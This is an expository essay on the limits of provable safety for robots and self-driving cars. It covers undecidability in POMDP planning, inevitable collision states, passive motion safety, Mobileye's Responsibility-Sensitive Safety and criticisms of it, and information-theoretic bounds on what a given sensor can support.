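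Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a proof in 1989 that this is impossible, and Rote (2024) sets it out in full in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. The proof starts from a simple kind of computer with a short program and two counters. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. With unlimited counters, such a machine can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so the halting problem is undecidable for these machines too.

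If the machine halts, we can write a complete record of its run as a word, in which a counter value of 22 appears as 22 copies of a symbol. The automaton reads a supposed record and checks whether it follows the program's rules. Its fixed memory is enough for this, except that it cannot directly check whether a counter has the right value from one step to the next, because the values can be larger than any it can store.

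The automaton gets around this by tossing coins. Suppose it has to check whether a block of a's is as long as the block of b's after it. It tosses a red coin twice for every a, an orange coin twice for every b, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter. If the blocks are equally long, it tosses all four coins equally often, so the chance that the red or orange coin lands heads every time equals the chance that the blue or green coin does.

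With 10 a's and 22 b's, however, the automaton tosses the red coin only 20 times, and the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin lands heads every time with probability 2⁻²⁰, while the blue or the green coin does so with probability at most 2⁻³¹. The pair that includes the red coin is therefore at least 2,048 times as likely to produce an unbroken run of heads as the blue and green pair. The ratio might not be this large when the block lengths differ by less than 12, so the automaton also counts the difference, restarting from zero after every 12, and detects those cases directly.

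The automaton runs a check like this on every pair of consecutive counter values. It counts a vote that the record is correct if the second pair of coins wins every check, and a vote that the record is wrong if the first pair does. Almost always, neither pair wins them all, so the word has to repeat the record a huge number of times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" vote and rejects after ten "wrong" votes.

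For a genuine record, the two votes are equally likely, so the chance that ten "wrong" votes come first is 1 in 1,024. For a false record, a "wrong" vote is at least 2,048 times as likely as a "correct" one. So if the machine halts, some word has more than a 99% chance of acceptance. If it doesn't halt, every word has at most a 1% chance. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

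No algorithm can reliably approximate the best plan's chance of reaching the goal either, because none can reliably tell a POMDP where that chance is close to 1 from one where it is close to 0. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, since a random mixture of plans cannot do better than the best plan in it, as *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) notes in its own version of the reduction.

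The problem can be undecidable even for a small model. Rote describes a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which it is undecidable when only the probabilities of the starting states vary. For a robot, this means that the world model and the actions stay the same and only the initial belief changes.

The plan does have to be long. Rote estimates that for a machine that halts after m steps, the word must repeat the record about 5 × 4^(m²) times. For m = 5, that is more than five quadrillion repetitions. A robot that made ten decisions a second for 20 years would make about six billion decisions.

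### Which problems remain solvable

Avoiding a collision forever is easier in one respect than reaching a goal, because an algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability of staying safe, to any precision, in every POMDP (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*). Roughly, a policy that keeps taking a risk of at least some fixed size will eventually crash, so a policy with a good chance of staying safe forever has to end up in situations with almost no further risk, which might mean parking. But Madani and colleagues proved that, as with reaching a goal, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy can avoid a bad state with a probability above an exact threshold.

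In principle, an algorithm could establish that the best policy stays safe with a probability between 99.90% and 99.91%. This would show whether any policy can meet a given safety threshold, unless the threshold falls within that range. But a car can stay safe by remaining parked, and requiring it to arrive without a collision makes this a goal-reaching problem again.

Discounting also makes approximation possible. Many planners multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first N steps total at most γᴺ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, this falls below 0.01 at N = 149, so a planner can ignore later steps and be wrong by less than 0.01. The remaining problem is finite but may still be very hard, since there are about 10⁴⁵ observation histories of that length even with only two possible observations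 per step.

Discounting has a serious drawback for safety: a policy can meet a guarantee about discounted cost and still be quite dangerous later in the journey. At ten decisions a second, 149 steps last about 15 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision 10 seconds from now counts for only 0.6% as much as a collision now (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

If the specification requires safety with certainty, the exact probabilities no longer matter, and the robot only needs to track the set of possible states. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) gives the rule for updating this set after each action and observation. The new set contains every state that the action could have led to from any state in the old set, except those that do not fit the observation.

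To find a safe policy, an algorithm can list every set of states that contains no collision. It then deletes each set from which every action could lead to a collision or to a set already deleted, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the robot's initial set remains, a safe policy exists. The algorithm always finishes, but each extra state doubles the number of sets. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) states that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, so some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

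In the van example, both states remain possible however often the car looks and sees no child. A car that had to be safe with certainty would drive very slowly past every parked van.

Some requirements cannot be met by a policy that remembers only the set of possible states. Suppose the fraction of time a robot spends in the right place must approach 100% in the long run. Chatterjee and Chmelík constructed a POMDP in which a policy with a small memory of a different kind achieves such a goal with certainty, but no policy based only on the set of possible states does. Deciding whether a finite-memory policy can achieve such a goal in a given POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, and the problem is undecidable if the policy's memory may be infinite.

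Restrictions on the world model can help too. Fijalkow and colleagues studied POMDPs in which, once the robot knows the state, it can always work out the next one from its action and observation. They proved that an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal in all such models. The van example belongs to this class because the child stays still, but it wouldn't if the child could wander off unseen. The algorithm's running time is triply exponential, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

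### Checking a policy that someone has already chosen

A manufacturer seeking a safety guarantee can choose one policy, which need not be the best, and calculate how often it fails. If the policy has a finite memory and the model has a finite number of states, each combination of a state and a memory setting becomes one state of a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. Solving a set of linear equations gives the probability that the chain ever reaches a collision. A model with 10,000 states and a controller with 50 memory settings give at most 500,000 equations, which a computer can solve in polynomial time even though the robot's operation has no time limit.

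Consider a car that keeps looking until it has had two clear looks in a row, and then passes at normal speed. This sounds at least as cautious as the plan in the table that passes after two clear looks. Suppose the child is there, and let x be the probability that the car eventually passes if its last look was not clear, and y the probability if its last look was clear. Then

x = 0.3y + 0.7x and y = 0.3 + 0.7x.

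The first equation gives x = y, and the second then gives x = y = 1. The car will eventually have two misleading looks in a row, so whenever a child is there, the car hits the child. The overall collision probability is 10%, the same as if the car had never looked. Under the earlier plan, in which the car crawls past after any sign of movement, the probability is 0.9%.

Finding a good controller of this kind is harder than checking one. Bovy and colleagues list the search for the best finite-state controller among the NP-complete problems for POMDPs. One could also evaluate controllers with more and more memory. If some policy reaches the goal with a probability above the threshold, this search will eventually find one that does. If no such policy exists, the search will never stop, and no other algorithm can confirm in every case that none exists.

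Evaluating a policy is fast only relative to the number of states. Engineers usually describe a world by its variables, such as whether a lane is free or a light is green, and 40 yes-or-no variables give about a trillion states. Rintanen shows in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* that evaluation can take exponential time for models described this compactly. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected reward of a compactly described policy is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE, even over a fixed number of steps. A designer who wants a policy that is easy to verify therefore has a reason to keep both the policy and the model small.

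### Several robots with different views

When two cars approach a crossing from different streets, each may see things that the other cannot. If they shared every observation instantly, a single planner could control both, and the problem would be an ordinary POMDP. A decentralised POMDP describes the case where each car must act on its own observations. The designer can choose both policies together in advance, but neither car knows during the drive what the other has seen.

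*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that finding the best policies is NEXPTIME-complete, even for two robots and a horizon shorter than the number of states, so no fast algorithm can solve every case.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The board has exponentially many squares, but a short string of bits can identify any one of them. Each robot receives the position of one random square and answers with a tile, without knowing which square the other received. The tiles must match if the squares are neighbours, and they must be identical if the squares are the same. The robots can only be sure of success if they agreed on a correct tiling of the whole board beforehand. A single planner that knew both squares could just pick two tiles that match.

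### How well current solvers perform

Practical solvers rarely look for an exact optimum. Offline solvers compute a policy before the robot starts. SARSOP, one of the best known, finds good actions for selected beliefs that the robot is likely to reach. Online solvers replan at every step from the current belief. POMCP, an early and influential one, samples possible states from the belief and simulates possible outcomes of different action sequences. *VOiLA* (2026) describes how later solvers such as DESPOT make the search more efficient and how POMCPOW extends it to continuous observations.

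*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) compares several of these on seven benchmark problems. SARSOP sets the standard on small and medium-sized problems, but it needs a model with all the probabilities written out, while the others need only a simulator. The online solvers had 3 seconds to plan each step, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 42 m.

Parallel hardware has made online planning much faster. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) introduces VOPP, a solver that runs tens of thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. On three large benchmarks, it was at least 20 times as efficient as HyP-DESPOT, the previous best parallel solver, and on some it was more than 100 times as fast. Graphics processors are less suited to simulating traffic, because simulated drivers react differently. When threads in a group take different branches, the processor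 has to run those branches one after another, so *Vec-QMDP* (2026) plans for real-time driving on ordinary processors instead.

This speed does not guarantee safety, because a high average benchmark score does not bound the probability of a collision. An online solver is also hard to evaluate as a finite controller, because its next action depends on a large random search.

Some methods provide bounds. Heuristic search value iteration, an offline method, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value, and for discounted problems the gap between them shrinks towards zero. PRISM and Storm, two programs for verifying probabilistic systems, compute sound bounds on the probability of reaching a goal with no discount or time limit. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, because of the undecidability theorem, no method can guarantee that such bounds converge for every POMDP. But a designer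 who needs a 99% chance of success only needs the lower bound to reach 99%, which can happen even if the two bounds never converge.

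## Can every collision be avoided?

Some collisions are physically unavoidable, however well a car plans. Designers can deal with these either by making the car drive more slowly or by guaranteeing something weaker than zero collisions.

### Stopping within the distance the car can see

As in the earlier braking example, a car needs a distance of vτ + v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed, τ its response time and a its braking rate. Setting this equal to the clear distance ahead, D, gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop:

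v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

A vehicle that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² (stronger than the 6 m/s² in the earlier example) can travel at up to 24.6 m/s, or about 88 km/h, and still stop within 50 m of clear view. If a person could emerge 10 m ahead, the limit falls to about 33 km/h.

| Clear distance | Dry road (8 m/s²), 0.5 s response | Dry road, instant response | Wet road (4 m/s²), 0.5 s response |
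|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h | 14 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 3 m | 14 km/h | 25 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 46 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 50 m | 88 km/h | 102 km/h | 65 km/h |

The column for an instant response shows the most that faster computing could achieve. A car doing 50 km/h would still hit someone who appeared 10 m ahead, but at about 21 km/h instead of 43 km/h. A quick response therefore helps even when it cannot prevent the collision. Steering may avoid some collisions that braking can't, if there is free space beside the obstacle.

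A vehicle needs more room to avoid an obstacle that is moving towards it than one that is stationary. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) considers a robot moving at speed v on a straight track, with an object approaching it at a constant speed u. Because the object keeps coming even if the robot stops, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is retreating as fast as the object advances. This requires an initial gap of (v + u)²/2a, where a is the robot's deceleration. At 10 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the robot needs 6.3 m for a stationary object but 14.1 m for one approaching at 5 m/s.

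### States from which no action helps

*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall only 2 m away. The vehicle hasn't hit anything yet, but braking or steering can't prevent a collision. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named such states and studied their properties. A state is an inevitable collision state if every sequence of controls the robot could apply from then on eventually leads to a collision. The state includes the robot's velocity as well as its position, so a robot at a given spot on the road may be able to avoid a collision at 20 km/h but not at 60 km/h.

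From any state that is not an inevitable collision state, at least one trajectory avoids collisions forever. A robot that stays out of inevitable collision states therefore never collides, provided that its model of the world is correct.

Fraichard argues that, in general, a robot has to consider its own dynamics, the future motion of other objects and an unlimited time horizon. The last requirement is the least obvious. Suppose a delivery robot has entered a dead-end alley 60 m long, and a street sweeper as wide as the alley turns in behind it at 1 m/s. If the sweeper doesn't stop, it will reach the robot within a minute whatever the robot does. A planner that looks 10 seconds ahead may find plenty of collision-free motions and miss the trap. A planner that looks a minute ahead would detect it, but could miss the same trap in a longer alley.

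A finite horizon is enough in some cases. For example, if nothing else moves, the robot only needs to look as far ahead as the time it takes to stop.

Fraichard examined the navigation methods of several museum tour-guide robots and a robotic wheelchair, and found that none met all three requirements. The tour guides Rhino and Minerva treated moving people as stationary. The wheelchair, MAid, took people's velocities into account but ignored any collision beyond a fixed horizon. These robots had all run in crowds without noticeable collision problems, which Fraichard attributed to people keeping out of their way. He suggested that there could have been collisions if the people had been blind. A good record among attentive pedestrians is therefore weak evidence that a robot can avoid collisions by itself.

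Finding the inevitable collision states is difficult in practice. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations either rule out too many safe states or provide no proper guarantee. Its own algorithm achieves safety over an infinite time in two special cases, but not in general. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, uses a function whose sign shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision, given the assumed dynamics, obstacle shapes and disturbances. Because a robot needs the answer quickly, the dissertation uses models trained in advance on solutions for representative environments. A trained model could get the sign wrong near the boundary where it changes, so a safety proof would also need a bound on the model's error.

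### A speed limit for flying through a forest

Even a vehicle that knows the position of every obstacle can be moving too fast to avoid a collision. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, modeled a bird flying through an endless forest of randomly placed trees. They proved that above a critical speed, the bird will eventually hit a tree with probability 1, whatever algorithm plans its flight and even if it knows where all the trees are. At any lower speed, at least one endless collision-free path exists with probability 1.

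The theorem assumes that distant parts of the forest are almost independent of each other, that a slower bird can follow any path a faster one can, and that the bird's dynamics are the same everywhere.

Karaman and Frazzoli worked out a simple case in more detail. The bird flies forwards at a constant speed and can move sideways at up to a fixed speed. Each tree has a "shadow" in front of it, a region from which the bird can no longer avoid the tree, so every point in the shadow is an inevitable collision state. If the bird flies forwards 10 times as fast as it can move sideways, the shadow of a tree with a radius of 1 m begins about 10 m before the tree's centre. If it flies 30 times as fast, the shadow begins about 30 m before the centre.

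Two overlapping shadows create a third in front of them, where the bird can avoid either tree only by flying into the other's shadow. This new shadow can overlap with others and create more. Above the critical speed, the shadows cover the whole forest.

The critical speed is hard to calculate. For an average of one tree of radius 1 m per 100 m², and a sideways speed of at most 1 m/s, the proved bounds on it are about 14 and 440 m/s. Above the upper bound, the chance of surviving for a time T falls exponentially with T. Karaman and Frazzoli also simulated forests with about 50,000 trees, 200 times for each combination of density and speed. The widest connected shadow grew abruptly near the critical speed, as the theory predicts.

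A drone could avoid this outcome by slowing down or hovering, which the bird in the model cannot do. Flying below the critical speed does not guarantee safety, because a drone that sees only nearby trees might not find the safe path that the theorem shows exists.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot among people could try to stay out of every place that anyone might reach. Suppose people stand on a grid about 4.5 m apart in a station concourse, and each can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After 2.1 seconds, someone could have reached any point in the concourse. A robot that has to keep clear of all these places for the next three seconds has no permitted move, so it stops. Standing still doesn't meet the requirement either, because someone could walk into it.

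A robot in a dense crowd may judge every path unsafe and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Better predictions reduce the area each person might occupy, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. There may be no gap between those paths. People get through because others make room for them, and a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed cannot take advantage of this.

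Planners can instead model how people and robots avoid each other. A robot that moves forwards because it expects someone to step aside may then get through the crowd, but any guarantee depends on that person stepping aside. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that avoiding all inevitable collision states makes a robot stop too often in crowds. They therefore estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot accept some risk. Their method also allows for obstacles that react to the robot.

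### Being at rest when a collision happens

A robot can also aim to be stationary whenever a collision occurs. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, call this passive motion safety. They adopted it because a robot that sees only part of an unknown, changing environment cannot, in general, guarantee that nothing will ever hit it.

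With this goal, the planner needs to look ahead only as far as the robot's stopping time, rather than indefinitely, because it only has to avoid braking inevitable collision states. *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* defines these as states from which every braking trajectory leads to a collision before the robot stops.

A warehouse robot that moves at 2 m/s, responds within 0.2 seconds and slows at 2 m/s² stops after 1.4 m and 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.8 m in that time, so the robot has to start responding while the person is at least 3.2 m away. It can always do this if its sensors detect people from far enough away and nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s.

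*Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) applies the same idea to robot arms near people. It assumes a maximum obstacle speed and scales the arm's speed so that the arm can always stop before contact. It allows contact after the arm has stopped, which fits existing safety standards for industrial robots.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) develops a controller that provably achieves passive safety, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision occurs. If every moving robot and obstacle follows this rule, there are no collisions, since a collision requires at least one of them to be moving. If another robot or obstacle breaks the rule, the robot will still be stationary when hit, which reduces the force of the collision.

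That guarantee is useful for a slow machine in a warehouse, but a car that stops on a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight at all. Braking is also a fallback when sensing is lost, with the same drawbacks.

On city streets, the main difficulty is that a passively safe car would have to drive very slowly. It could go only about 6 km/h wherever a child might step out 1 m ahead.

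### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a different specification in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They began with a car on a busy motorway with other cars on all sides. The car cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, and it could avoid such situations altogether only by staying in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that a single car cannot ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour.

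Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires that a car never causes a collision. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS has five basic rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
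- Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and τ the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc, and it then brakes at b_min or more. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r τ + ½ a_acc τ² + (v_r + a_acc τ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

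or zero if this expression is negative. The first three terms give the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 m during its response time, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore about 43 m.

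This distance depends heavily on the parameters. The rear car would need a gap of only 14 m if it were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² as well, but 68 m if it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these values determine which risks a driver may ignore.

### Why the following rule works

A gap shorter than the safe distance is "dangerous" in RSS, even if a collision is still a long way off. The rear car must then make a "proper response": during its response time, it may not accelerate faster than a_acc, and after that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off again while the gap is still dangerous.

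The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. Before it could hit the car in front, the gap would have to become dangerous. At that moment, the gap is exactly the safe distance, which is long enough for a proper response to prevent a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the rear car has stopped, in which case it waits for a safe gap before setting off. Either way, the rear car continues from a safe gap, so the same argument applies again.

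This deals with the indefinite future in Fraichard's third requirement, because the car checks one distance now and the induction covers all later times. The car also avoids the exponential searches of earlier sections, because it can consider each neighbour separately. With 20 cars nearby, it calculates 20 limits on its acceleration and obeys the strictest.

The rules were designed to make this possible. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

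Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rules for cars travelling along a lane and proves them safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. It also derives Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof.

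RSS relies on several assumptions:

- The car perceives other road users' positions and speeds correctly, and its hardware and software work.
- The car responds within τ and can brake at b_min or more on the road it is actually on.
- The car in front does not reverse or brake harder than b_max.
- The car knows the layout of the road and who has priority.
- Hidden road users move within stated speed limits.

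If one of these is false, a car that follows the rules may still crash. In the example with a 43 m gap, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². It then stops 5 m earlier, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h.

### Objections to RSS and the replies

Under RSS, a car can hit a person without breaking the rules. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light while the car has a green one. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it may drive at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. The car may also assume that nobody hidden behind a parked vehicle will suddenly run out.

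Mobileye defends such assumptions on its website with the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest car would drive slowly enough to stop even for a child who shot out on an electric bike, but it would block traffic, and no human drives like that. Mobileye says society already accepts a "reasonable risk" in return for mobility, and that regulators should define it formally. This is a good argument for a weaker specification than zero collisions. But it also means that Mobileye could meet its goal of zero crashes caused by its driving decisions even if its cars were in crashes that killed pedestrians.

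Sometimes RSS does not clearly assign blame to anyone. Suppose a car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment and the car behind it cannot do the same. RSS lets the following car assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead, so the follower is not responsible for hitting the stationary vehicle. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They chose not to require every driver to allow for a hidden stationary car, because at 30 m/s even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would then need a gap of about 45 m, more than motorway drivers commonly leave.

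*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises the more practical problem that a car cannot know all the physical quantities in the formula. Its own grip, the other car's brakes and the shape of the road all vary, sometimes widely. If the rear car in the example might be on ice that limits its braking to 1 m/s², while the car in front has full grip, the safe distance grows from 43 m to about 217 m. A car that always kept this distance could hardly use a busy road.

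Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. A car that switches between them can drive normally in good weather, but the guarantee then depends on the car recognising the conditions correctly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* points out that there is some probability that the conditions the car has selected do not include the actual ones.

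*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes motion with equations but does not state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive their consequences. It offers a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. The later proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* partly answers the objection by stating the rules for travel along a lane in a logic that a computer can check.

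An online exchange about the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how easily people can overstate what RSS proves. The post presents RSS as evidence that formal guarantees can work in the physical world. It proposes combining verified low-level software, measured sensor failure rates and a simple, verified program that stops a learned driving system from breaking the RSS rules. It originally said that if other cars follow the law, or all cars follow the rules, cars using RSS "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

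A critic replied in the comments that this was plainly false. The road might be more slippery than the car estimates, the software might misread the layout of the road, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. In the critic's view, RSS proves something about a very simplified world, and the hard part is showing that the real world is similar enough.

The author responded by changing "have" to "cause" and adding exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and events such as lightning strikes. But the author stood by the broader argument that no car can be guaranteed never to be hit, and that we call human drivers safe if they drive responsibly. The author also pointed out that RSS covers pedestrians. On a residential street, for example, a car has to be able to stop at least 50 cm from someone standing in the road.

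The critic was right about the original sentence, and the correction only partly fixes it, because a car with perfect sensors could still cause a crash if its brakes were weaker than the proof assumes. The author was right that a specification can be useful without ruling out every collision. They still disagree about whether a proof with this many conditions justifies calling a car "provably safe", a question that also runs through the wider dispute over provable safety. The proof cannot settle this because it does not include how often drivers brake harder than b_max, roads are icier than they look, or children run out from behind vans.

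## How much safety can a given sensor support?

RSS assumes that the car perceives other road users correctly, but real sensors miss some objects and report others in the wrong place. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) proves an upper limit on how well any policy can perform a given task with a given sensor. The limit holds for neural networks of any size, regardless of training or computing power.

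### A limit on every policy

The limit depends on two quantities. One is the blind score, the best average score the robot could reach without any sensor. Scores range from 0 to 1. If a run scores 1 when the robot avoids a collision and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the probability of avoiding a collision.

The other quantity is the mutual information between the sensor's reading o and the state s of the world:

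I(o; s) = Σ p(s) p(o | s) log₂ [p(o | s) / p(o)]

The sum runs over all states and readings. It measures, in bits, how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average. A sensor that always correctly answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely provides one bit, and a sensor whose readings are independent of the state provides none.

The bound also needs a measure of how much two probabilities p and q differ:

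d(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Majumdar and colleagues proved that no policy can score more than the largest p for which d(p, blind score) ≤ I(o; s).

The mutual information between the state and the sensor's readings limits how far a policy's score can rise above the blind score, which is the best score possible without the sensor. If the readings came from unrelated runs, they would be useless, and no policy could beat the blind score. Mutual information measures how much the real combinations of state and reading differ from these mismatched ones, and no calculation on the readings can increase that difference.

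Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the car must pass on the other side. A sensor reports the correct side 90% of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the reading and −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits after it, so the sensor provides about 0.53 bits. Without the sensor, the car succeeds half the time. With it, the probability of success is at most the largest p for which the relative entropy d(p, 0.5) does not exceed the sensor's information, which is exactly 0.9. The car reaches this limit by always steering away from the side the sensor reports.

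If the specification requires a 95% chance of passing safely, no software can meet it with this sensor. The designer has to improve the sensor or change the task, for example by letting the car stop.

The bound can refute a claim of safety but can't support one, because even the best policy may fall short of it. For example, if the sensor takes two independent readings, they carry 0.74 bits together, which raises the bound to about 96%. The best policy still succeeds only 90% of the time, because it has to guess whenever the readings disagree.

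### Several steps

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step. For every sequence of earlier actions, it computes the possible states of the world and the best blind final action. It then uses the single-step bound to limit how much the last reading could improve on that action. It takes the result as the value of the last step and repeats the calculation one step earlier until it reaches the start.

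This requires a finite list of actions and a short task. Nine possible actions give 59,049 sequences of five steps, but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of fifty.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used the lava problem, a small standard POMDP. Five squares lie in a row, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. A robot starts on one of the four squares without lava, but it doesn't know which. At each of five steps, it gets a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

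A robot that goes left, right and right again reaches the goal from every starting square, because a wall stops it at the left end. This blind plan scores 3.425 on average, while a robot that always knew its position could score 4.1. For a sensor that reports squares at random, the algorithm gave a limit of 3.5, slightly above the blind plan's score. Calculating the limit took about 0.2 seconds for each level of sensor accuracy, compared with about 20 seconds to solve the POMDP exactly.

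In the second experiment, a robot moves sideways to stay under a falling ball. No plan works well without sensing, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. Majumdar and colleagues compared the limit with the score of a standard controller that combines noisy readings over time. The score fell as the noise increased, much as the limit predicted. With a perfect sensor, the controller scored higher than the limit for a sensor whose error in the ball's horizontal position had a standard deviation of half a metre.

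The third experiment is the closest to driving. A robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and chooses one of ten fixed paths after a single reading from a depth sensor, which measures distances along several rays. Each ray has a small chance of missing an obstacle, and the distances it reports are noisy. With 5 rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. With 50 rays, a trained neural network avoided a collision about 86% of the time. The 79% limit holds with only 95% confidence because the program estimated it from random samples.

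### Proving that one sensor is better than another

These two numbers prove that the 50-ray sensor is better for this task, since even the best possible policy for 5 rays would do worse than a network that already exists for 50. The same argument showed that a sensor with a range of 1.5 m beats one with a range of 0.9 m. If the network had managed only 75%, the comparison would have been inconclusive, though the 5-ray sensor might still have been worse.

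An older approach ranks one sensor above another if the first sensor's readings are enough to reproduce the second's. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this leaves most pairs unranked, such as a camera and a radar, because neither can reproduce the other's readings. Comparing sensors by their scores on a task avoids this problem, although their experiments compared only better and worse versions of the same kind of sensor.

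### The dispute over camera-only driving

The disagreement between Tesla, which relies on cameras, and Waymo, which uses a richer set of sensors, motivated the work of Majumdar and colleagues. Waymo's chief executive has said that cameras alone can't support full autonomy, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Tesla's Elon Musk has argued that radar made the combined signal noisier and that people drive with their eyes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

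In principle, an extra sensor cannot lower the best achievable score, because a policy can always ignore it. Musk's point about noise therefore concerns how well particular software combines the signals. His point about eyes suggests that vision can support human-level driving, but it doesn't show whether radar would allow safer driving than that in fog.

Crash reports do not settle the question either. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to Tesla's driver-assistance system in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data in July. Jalopnik reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is evidence against that system, but other software might have detected more in the same images or slowed down sooner.

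To prove that cameras are not enough, researchers would have to define the task, including the mix of weather and traffic and the minimum speed, and model the probability of every possible image in every situation. If the resulting limit on the safety of camera-only cars were below the required standard, no camera-only car could meet that standard. If a car with more sensors exceeded the limit, that would prove the extra sensors help. To prove that cameras are enough, researchers would need only one camera-only policy that meets the standard.

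The data that engineers usually collect cannot fill this gap. In *CODEI*, Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) measured how often combinations of sensors and detection algorithms missed objects or raised false alarms, and how these rates varied with factors such as distance, weather and light. They used the results to choose sensors for a car in 205 simulated urban scenarios. Cameras suited designs that minimised cost and weight, while lidar (laser scanning) suited those that minimised energy and computation. But these error rates describe a sensor paired with a particular algorithm, so a better algorithm might miss fewer objects with the same camera.

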